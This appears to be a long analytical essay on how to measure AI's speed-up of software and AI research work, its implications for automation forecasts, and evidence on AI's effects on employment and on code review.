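If the old model's uplift was 1.22 and the new model made the same kind of work 1.5 times as fast, the new uplift would be 1.83. An error in the first figure would throw off every later estimate by the same proportion, but it would not affect the measured rate of improvement, which forecasters most need to extend the trend. This method would require companies to keep old models available and developers to record time properly when running several agents.

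## What a measured speed-up implies about the share of work automated

A forecaster could not derive a date from an accurate uplift figure alone. The Automated Coder milestone concerns whether a company could do without its programmers, so the forecaster also has to estimate how much of their work AI has taken over. That estimate depends heavily on what people do with the time AI saves them.

### A fixed list of tasks

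Suppose a worker has a fixed list of tasks. AI speeds up some of them, which used to fill a share f of the working day, by a factor of s, and the others take as long as before. The uplift, U, is then

U = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. If the tasks AI takes on no longer need any human time, f/s drops to zero and the formula rearranges to

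f = 1 − 1/U

By this formula, an uplift of 1.25 means that AI has automated 20% of the work, an uplift of 2 means 50%, and an uplift of 20 means 95%. The AI Futures Project's figure of 32 for the Automated Coder corresponds to 97%, although the project's own model uses a more complicated curve to relate automation to uplift. Uplift rises slowly at first and much faster as automation nears 100%. Automating the first half of the work doubles a worker's speed, and so does going from 95% to 97.5%, which raises uplift from 20 to 40.

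Usually, though, people still have to give instructions and check the results, so s is finite. The table shows the share of the original work that AI must help with to produce a given uplift.

| Uplift | AI's tasks need no human time | They need a tenth of the old time | They need a fifth of the old time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 63% |
| 4 | 75% | 83% | 94% |
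| 20 | 95% | Impossible | Impossible |

If instructions and checking take a fifth of the time a task used to take, uplift can never exceed 5, however much work people delegate. A company with an uplift of 20 must have made checking very quick or stopped doing most of it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Claude now also reviews every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which suggests that AI review is useful but can't yet replace other checks.

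For any s, 1 − 1/U is also the share of human hours that AI saves on the fixed list. An uplift of 2 could mean that AI does half the tasks alone, or that it halves the time for every task and does none of them alone. A company that lost its programmers could still get half the work done in the first case, but none of it in the second. Unless AI slows some tasks down, 1 − 1/U is the largest share of the work that it could be doing without people, and the true share could be zero.

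### When people change what they do

The formula also requires f to be a share of working time before AI arrived. If AI makes half the work four times as fast, the uplift is 1.6, but those tasks then fill only 20% of the shorter day. A researcher who surveyed staff at that point and put 20% into the formula would get an uplift of only 1.18. For f′, a share of time measured with AI in use, the correct version is

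U = (1 − f′) + f′ × s

which gives 1.6 again.

People also fill the time they save with new tasks. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that together cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody was going to spend four years on these fixes, so counting them as four years of automated work would be misleading.

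The share of code that AI writes is a misleading measure of automation for the same reason. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, but engineers were also merging about eight times as much code per day as they had in 2024. The remaining fifth would be up to 1.6 times an engineer's entire former output, though other software generates some of it automatically. Most of Claude's code is therefore additional to what people used to write, and the 80% figure doesn't measure how many hours of the old work people no longer do.

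### Combining code with other work

Economists model such changes with a production function, a formula for how much a worker or company produces from given amounts of different inputs. For an AI researcher, the inputs could be code and everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting the results.

The simplest version is the Cobb-Douglas function, in which a given percentage increase in code always has the same percentage effect on output:

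research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If they spent half their time coding, 10% more code produces just under 5% more research.

The constant-elasticity function is more flexible because it lets the forecaster choose how easily code can replace other work. This is the elasticity of substitution, σ:

research output = [β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

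METR researcher Thomas Kwa compares inputs with a low elasticity to left and right shoes, since more of one is useless without more of the other, and inputs with a high elasticity to butter and margarine. An elasticity of 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas function. If AI makes each hour of coding g times as productive, and researchers divide their time in the best way, the uplift is

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

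When the elasticity is zero, this becomes the fixed-task formula, with β replacing f and g replacing s. Reading an uplift figure as a share of work automated therefore assumes that extra code has no value without a matching amount of everything else.

### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026, Kwa used these functions to estimate researcher uplift from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding, which was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and that AI helped with nothing else. The Cobb-Douglas function then gives

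U = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Kwa's most useful finding is that the elasticity hardly affects this result. The second column of the table gives the results of his formula if coding were eight times as fast per hour. The other columns give his own results for an eightfold rise in the amount of code.

| Elasticity | Uplift from 8 times the speed | Uplift from 8 times the code | Coding speed-up this requires | Time then spent coding |
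|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | Impossible | | |
| 0.3 | 2.00 | 2.56 | About 114 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 2.75 | 23.3 | 17% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 8.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.91 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 3.07 | 4.2 | 95% |

If code can't easily replace other work, researchers who can code faster will spend more of their time on the other work. To still produce eight times as much code, they would need coding to have become enormously faster, which would free a lot of time. If code can easily replace other work, they will spend nearly all day coding, so a fourfold speed-up is enough to explain the extra output. The uplift is close to 2.8 either way. Kwa therefore prefers to estimate uplift from how much code people produce, which reflects how they have chosen to spend their time, rather than from how fast they produce it.

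The result is less robust than it looks in the table. Elasticity has almost no effect only because output happened to rise by a factor of about e², or 7.4. If output had risen 20-fold, elasticities between 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts from 3.4 to 6.0. The uplift also depends heavily on the share of time researchers spent coding. It would be 1.9 if that share were 30% and 4.3 if it were 70%. Kwa acknowledges that a more thorough analysis should vary this share.

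His calculation is also evidence against the fixed-task reading. If coding takes half the time and AI helps with nothing else, the fixed-task formula allows an uplift of at most 2, and code output could at most double. A forecaster who entered an uplift of 2.83 into the formula would conclude that AI had automated 65% of the work, even though the calculation assumes that AI helps with only 50%.

### Longer and less useful code

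The eightfold figure counts lines, and Anthropic calls it almost certainly an overstatement of the real productivity gain. Kwa considers three corrections.

AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa models this by assuming that the speed-up on important code is the cube root of the speed-up on unimportant code. If unimportant code took 30% to 90% of coding time before AI, uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

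AI may also use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing the eightfold rise by the middle estimate of 1.83, which Kwa calls sketchy, gives about 4.4. Together with the first correction, this lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about a factor of two. Code per person went from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise, and newer models don't seem much wordier.

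Finally, some of the code may be for the low-value jobs that METR calls Cadillac tasks. In the constant-elasticity function, each extra piece of code is already worth less than the last, so a further deduction is justified only if researchers write more low-value code than the function implies.

Kwa concludes that researcher uplift from coding agents is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one measure. Rush argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. In the Cobb-Douglas model, that gives an uplift of only 1.6. Kwa's figure could also be too low, because AI presumably helps with some work besides coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, his original 2.83 would become 3.22.

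The disagreement is about the code itself, so Anthropic could largely settle it by reviewing a random sample of changes from before and after coding agents arrived. Reviewers could compare what the changes do, without knowing when or how each was written.

### From researchers to the pace of AI progress

Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

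pace of research = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With computing power unchanged, doubling the pace takes a researcher uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Kwa thinks that would require AI to automate more than 90% of coding. An uplift of 2.83, his Cobb-Douglas estimate, would raise the pace by a factor of only 1.77.

This helps explain how Anthropic could report an eightfold rise in code but no doubling in the pace of progress. In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview put the acceleration well short of a sustained doubling due to AI, and described it as mostly faster engineering, with little improvement in research judgement. Anthropic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't check the finding, but it is compatible with Kwa's.

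Newer evidence suggests a speed-up closer to a doubling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae reports that Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes unreleased models. The estimate depends even more on the method than on the choice of models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

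METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.72, which requires a researcher uplift of 2.7 in Greenblatt's formula. That uplift is close to Kwa's estimate, although he used lines of code and METR used benchmark scores. The agreement may be luck, because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the acceleration corresponds to researcher uplifts of roughly 1.5 to 5.7, and its comparison period runs to October 2025, when AI was already helping to some extent.

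Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. In a reply carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions, says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up research, and promises the company's own analysis within weeks.

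Greenblatt's formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, so it assumes an elasticity of 1 between labour and computing power. Unlike in Kwa's calculation, the elasticity makes a large difference here. If it were 0.5, with the same initial weights, researchers would have to be 11 times as productive to double the pace of progress, and no amount of labour could raise the pace by more than a factor of 2.2. The twelvefold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported would make progress 3.9 times as fast in Greenblatt's formula, but only 2.0 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.5, which is close to what METR measured. So the staff may be exaggerating, or they may be right, with a shortage of computing power holding back progress. Timing could also explain part of the gap, because the staff were describing a model they had just received, while METR's figure covers a whole year.

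Researcher or coding uplift is more relevant than the pace of progress for estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, because that milestone concerns labour. The pace of progress determines how soon later systems arrive.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Faster progress brings better AI sooner, which could speed up progress again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether this feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or computing power.

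They start from the finding that new ideas get harder to find. By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples each year, meaning that a given level of capability needs a third as much training compute as the year before. The number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so each tripling of efficiency has coincided with a tripling of research effort. For progress to speed up by itself, each tripling of efficiency would have to improve AI enough to more than triple research effort, with no new staff or chips.

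Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to Epoch AI's index of capabilities. For the feedback to be strong enough, each point would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has raised productivity by around 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, tripling efficiency does not quite double research effort. They conclude that the feedback is too weak for now but is getting stronger.

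That conclusion depends on numbers nobody knows well. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that figure is used and their other assumptions are kept, the requirement falls from 15% to about 7%, and the feedback is already strong enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If this means that total research effort has been growing fivefold a year, the requirement rises to about 23%. The 9% also comes from self-reports, so any exaggeration would make the feedback look stronger than it is. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

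Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broader ones that raise economic output. The algorithmic abilities could improve quickly while the broader ones lagged, for example because other kinds of work had too little training data.

### Counting the work directly

Anthropic has also tried to measure the automated share without inferring it from uplift. Its R&D Automation Index uses internal records such as Slack messages to sort the company's AI research and development by how much of it Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. One level down, it "collaborates" by doing large parts of the task under close direction. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up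 from less than 1% in February, and collaborated on or led more than 90%.

An invented example shows what these shares could mean for uplift. Suppose a task that Claude leads needs a tenth of the human time it once did, a task on which it collaborates needs half, and the remaining 10% of the work is unchanged. If the shares refer to the hours the work would have taken without AI, then

U = 1 / (0.10 + 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.26 × 0.1) = 2.2

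Most of the uncertainty in the uplift estimate comes from the 64% of work in the middle category, about which Anthropic has published least. If collaboration saved a fifth of the time instead of half, uplift would fall to 1.6, and if it saved three-quarters, uplift would be 3.5. The much-quoted 26% adds little uncertainty. Even if the tasks Claude leads needed no human time at all, uplift would rise only to 2.4.

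The weighting matters just as much. If the index is weighted by how people divide their time now, the f′ version of the formula applies, and the same speed-ups give an uplift of 4.0. The index can also rise without Claude taking over any existing work, if staff use Claude to produce many small things that nobody would have made before. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of relying on AI to judge AI's work.

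The share of work that AI does can also differ from its contribution to progress. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare a research agent to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging apples. The robot might pick most of the crop and still save little time if people could have picked those apples quickly. Conversely, AI can affect progress even if it does no work fully autonomously. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

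### Data that would reconcile the estimates

The most useful addition to the index would be the hours people spend on each type of task. Anthropic could publish how long people spent on it before AI, how long they spend now, and how much of it they complete. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of AI research tasks, which companies could use to classify their usage logs and to ask researchers about their gains on each task. The index would then produce an uplift figure that anyone could compare with Kwa's.

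The same records would test Kwa's model. If researchers now spend 17% of their time coding, his table implies an elasticity of 0.5 and a 23-fold coding speed-up. If they still spend half their time coding, it implies an elasticity of 1 and an 8-fold speed-up. The records would also replace his guess that researchers spent 50% of their time coding before AI with a measured share.

Working out how labour and computing power combine is harder. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving research teams different amounts of each, but expect this to be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But doubling may be too small a change to be informative. With Greenblatt's weights, twice the labour would speed up research by a factor of 1.46 at an elasticity of 1 and 1.38 at an elasticity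 of 0.5, and managers' guesses are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish the two. Ten times the labour would give factors of 3.5 and 2.0, which even rough answers might distinguish.

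## Occupations AI could affect and the work it has taken over

Anthropic can look up which tasks its staff give to Claude, but nobody has such records for a whole economy. Economists instead estimate which tasks AI could do, look at what people use it for, and check whether jobs have changed where those tasks are common. So far, the estimates of what AI could do are very large, but the changes in employment are small except among young workers.

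### How researchers estimate exposure

The most widely used ratings of how much AI could affect each occupation come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). *GPTs are GPTs* uses O*NET, a US government database that splits each occupation into tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes.

Some tasks require extra software. A model can't reorder a shop's stock, for instance, without access to the stock records. The usual score, called β, therefore gives a task 1 if a model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 if it couldn't do so even with that software. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks.

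Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. A model alone could halve the time for two of them, and with extra software it could do the same for five more. The occupation's β is then 0.45. Exposure is 0.2 if none of the software exists and 0.7 if all of it does. Changing the assumption about software can therefore more than triple the score, even with the same model.

Eloundou and colleagues found that AI could affect at least 10% of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%. The number of "exposed jobs" reported in headlines therefore depends heavily on the cut-off. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), for example, counts a job as exposed only if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

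A high score does not mean that an occupation will lose jobs. An occupation would score 100% even if AI only halved the time each task takes. Half as many people could then produce the same output, but if lower prices doubled demand, employers would still need all their current workers. Eloundou and colleagues also do not forecast whether or when people will adopt the technology.

### What usage records add

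Anthropic (2026) compared these ratings with what people ask Claude to do. Tasks that a model alone could speed up accounted for 68% of use, and tasks rated out of reach accounted for 3%. The ratings are old but still a good guide to where people use AI.

Exposure scores are a much poorer guide to how much of the work AI does. According to Anthropic, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones, as judged by the β measure. The company therefore also calculates "observed exposure" from the tasks that appear in Claude's usage records, giving more weight to fully automated use, where a company's software sends requests to Claude without a person typing them. The Decoder reports that programmers and customer service workers are the most exposed on this measure, that actual use is far below its theoretical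 potential, and that unemployment in the affected occupations had not risen.

The usage data come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports in which Claude classifies conversations as "automative" if the user hands over the task and "augmentative" if the user works through it with Claude. Automative use does not always amount to realized automation, because the user may discard the answer, redo it, or have asked for something that nobody would otherwise have made.

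The January 2026 edition of the Index estimates how often Claude succeeds, using data from November 2025. Anthropic weights each task by Claude's success rate and the task's importance to the job. Claude did well on large parts of some jobs, such as data entry, but succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer. The June 2026 edition adds a survey, in which respondents thought AI could do more of their work than observed exposure suggests. Over 35% expected it to be able to do most of their work within a year. People who answer an AI company's survey are probably keener on AI than most workers, so their answers are weak evidence about a typical office.

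One company's records also leave out everyone who uses a rival's product or no AI at all. More seriously, they don't measure how much work people do without Claude. If 1% of Claude's conversations concern bookkeeping, those conversations could cover most of the world's bookkeeping or almost none of it. To estimate the share of work automated, a forecaster also needs the total amount of work, which no AI company can observe.

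### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, turns exposure into an effect on the whole economy. He estimates the gain in total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. The calculation is a product of three numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

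About 20% of tasks are exposed, based on Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. Firms could profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks, or "about 5%" in MIT Sloan's summary. The average saving on those tasks is about 14.4% of their total cost. If labour makes up roughly half the cost, this means saving a little over a quarter of the labour. The result is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

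or 0.66% over ten years, the upper limit given in the working-paper version of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. The first version (2024) gave 0.71%. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. MIT Sloan puts the corresponding gain in GDP at about 1%.

The arithmetic is sound, but each input could easily be different. The 23%, for example, comes from research on computer vision, not language models. The table shows how the result changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

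| Assumption | Share of all tasks automated | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 0.66% |
| Half of exposed tasks worth automating | 10% | 1.4% |
| All exposed tasks worth automating | 20% | 2.9% |
| Half of all tasks exposed | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Cost saving twice as large | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Half exposed, half of those worth automating, saving twice as large | 25% | 7.2% |

Changing any one of the three inputs does not make the effect dramatic, but moderate changes to all three raise it elevenfold because the inputs multiply. Better AI would probably raise all three together, since a more capable model can do more tasks, its work needs less checking, and it saves more time on each task.

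The formula also works only for small changes. If AI halved the cost of every task, the formula would give a gain of 50%, but the economy could produce twice as much from the same resources, a gain of 100%. With a 90% saving, the formula gives 90%, while the true gain is 900%. The formula is therefore a reasonable way to estimate what AI with roughly known abilities will add to the economy over a decade, but it can't show when AI will be able to do most work. Acemoglu's result is low because he assumes limited abilities, so citing it as evidence that those abilities will stay limited is circular.

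### Danish workers and their employers

The most detailed employment study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), links AI use to official records of pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. The late-2024 round had about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. They then compared how earnings and hours changed for chatbot users and non-users after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

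Chatbot users earned more than non-users, by about 9% if their employer encouraged the tools and 4% if not, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. After its release, their pay and hours changed no differently from those of non-users. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% by December 2024. This held even for people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day. Among users, 97.7% said AI had not affected their earnings.

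About 43% of workers had employers who encouraged chatbot use. Among those whose employer also provided training and its own chatbot, 93% had used a chatbot for work. Most users (85%) spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as checking AI's output or detecting AI-written homework. Recorded hours can therefore stay the same while AI takes over part of a job.

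Early-career employment also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark. Early-career workers made up about 8% of employment in the occupations studied, and this share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce their share of early-career workers any more than others did. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate from the margin of error that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of the fall, or less than a quarter.

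This is strong evidence about chatbots in 2023 and 2024 but much weaker evidence about current AI, because the records end before coding agents became widespread. If time horizons have doubled every four months since December 2024, systems from that month had about a fiftieth of today's horizon. The comparison could also miss employers who stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they used it. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that effects on non-users were small, partly because almost none of them reported any change in earnings, but people who were never hired could not have reported one.

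### Young workers in the United States

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used US payroll records from ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employed between 3.5 and 5 million people. The paper found no sign of widespread job loss. Overall employment grew by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%.

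Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study of California by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people tend to delegate tasks to Claude, not those where they mostly use it for assistance. One possible reason for the fall is that AI is good at textbook knowledge,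 which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at knowledge that comes from experience.

The table shows how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other differences between occupations. The figures come from firms with records back to 2018. They do not establish that AI caused the gap.

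| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All of the above | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for education roughly halves the gap, and with all the adjustments combined it could be zero. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, adjusting for education gives a fairer estimate. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn in formal education, that adjustment removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

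The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients, who tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but about 2 in a large Census Bureau survey, where it may have been zero. The two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points, so the finding is better supported for office work than for the economy as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that their estimates comparing workers within the same firm have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

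### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that much of the apparent effect of AI comes from remote work. Both AI and remote work mainly affect people who work at computers, and the usual measures of exposure to the two have a correlation of 0.77 across occupations. Remote work makes junior staff harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms have less reason to hire them.

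Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analyzed exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, high exposure to either predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer junior staff later.

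The timing supports them too. The relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release (Deming, *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, 2026). Fortune (2026) describes other research that attributes the whole rise in relative youth unemployment to fields where people can work remotely. Those are largely the fields most exposed to AI, so that finding cannot separate the effect of remote work from that of AI.

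Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the argument on their own data. Using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work reduced the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points, and the gap also appeared in occupations that people can't do from home. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as possible, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They suspect the two studies disagree because their own uses payrolls, while Lambert and Schindler's uses online CVs and job advertisements.

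Remote work probably explains some of the early decline, and the Danish results also suggest that AI had little to do with the decline before 2025. Remote work is a less convincing explanation for what has happened since, because the ADP gap between the most and least exposed fifths grew from an average of 13 points in 2024 to about 20 by mid-2026, years after the shift to remote work. Deming suggests that the two causes may be connected, because remote work turned junior jobs into separate, written tasks of the kind AI can do. If so, there may be no clear way to divide the decline between them.

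### What small effects can say about dates

A large change in one group can be hard to see in national totals. The exposed occupations employed about 57% of the 22-to-25-year-olds in the ADP data, so an 11% fall in their employment in those occupations eliminated about 6% of the age group's jobs. But the group makes up less than a tenth of the workforce, so the loss was less than 0.6% of all jobs, in a period when total employment grew by 6%. AI could have caused the entire loss without noticeably changing total employment.

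Employment data are better at ruling out claims about the present. They are inconsistent with AI having already replaced most of the labour in the occupations it could theoretically affect. They can also test predictions that have deadlines. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The ADP data are evidence against this happening at the early end of that one-to-five-year period, but most of the period is still ahead.

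It is much harder to infer from these data when AI will be able to do most remote work. A forecaster has to estimate how likely today's small effects would be if that date were near and if it were distant. Suppose she thinks AI has a 50% chance of reaching that level by 2030, and that small effects in mid-2026 were 95% likely if it will not. If they were 80% likely even on the short timeline, because firms take years to reorganize, her probability should fall only from 50% to 46%. If they were 40% likely, it should fall to 30%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much work AI should already have taken over if the short timeline is right, and few people who forecast short timelines have estimated that amount.

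The age pattern may become more informative than the totals. Among workers aged 26 to 30, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 5 points in the sample starting in 2018 and 7 points in the one starting in 2021, and only the second gap was too large to be chance. If AI is moving from textbook knowledge to work that depends on experience, the gap should grow in that group and then appear among people in their thirties, starting with occupations where people delegate most to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their main results every month, so this would show up far sooner than it did in the Danish records.

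## Why gains on tasks may be slow to reach output

Even when AI saves time on tasks, a firm or an economy may not produce noticeably more. This has two possible causes, which forecasters often treat as a single lag. AI may have sped up one step of a job while other steps still limit how much work people finish. Or firms may be putting staff time into reorganization and training, which are valuable but largely missing from output statistics. Gains from reorganization and training may eventually show up in those statistics, but where other steps limit the work, the gains will not arrive until something speeds up those steps.

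### Code review at one software company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the results using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use, so conditions were unusually favourable.

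By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. To isolate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% on adoption and kept rising with use, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level in their main estimate. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. Estimates of the average effect of adoption range from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

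The extra pull requests appear to be substantive. Their median size rose from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. Additional working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were contributing, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly, leaving written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. They approved about half without comment, as before.

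These figures imply that the number of pull requests with written reviewer comments grew only about 1.7-fold, not much faster than the number of reviewers. The company met its target largely by relaxing review, which was the limiting step. If it had insisted on comments for 39% of changes, and reviewers had found no more time for them, output per developer would have risen by about 13% instead of doubling.

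Whether that was a good decision depends on what the missing reviews would have caught. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, but that measure can miss code that is hard to maintain and faults that appear much later. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

AI adoption raised output by about 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the true effect could be zero. This fits METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed programmers down on large, long-established projects.

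### From code to software that people use

A pull request is only an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub through to finished releases. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because developers who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. The table gives the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

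| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 1.3 |

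Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by up to 180%, while releases rose by 30%. The last column adds up effects on different groups of developers, so it does not show the effect on any one developer.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is of little use without more work on the later stages. With the values that best fit their data, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if nothing else changed.

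The model's values were fitted to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Agents working alongside the developer had much larger effects on files, commits and pull requests than the model predicts. Agents working alone had close to the predicted effect on commits, but a far larger effect than predicted on pull requests. Both results probably arise because agents also help with later stages. The bottleneck is therefore moving closer to the finished product, and the gap between gains in coding and gains in releases could narrow as AI takes on more of the process.

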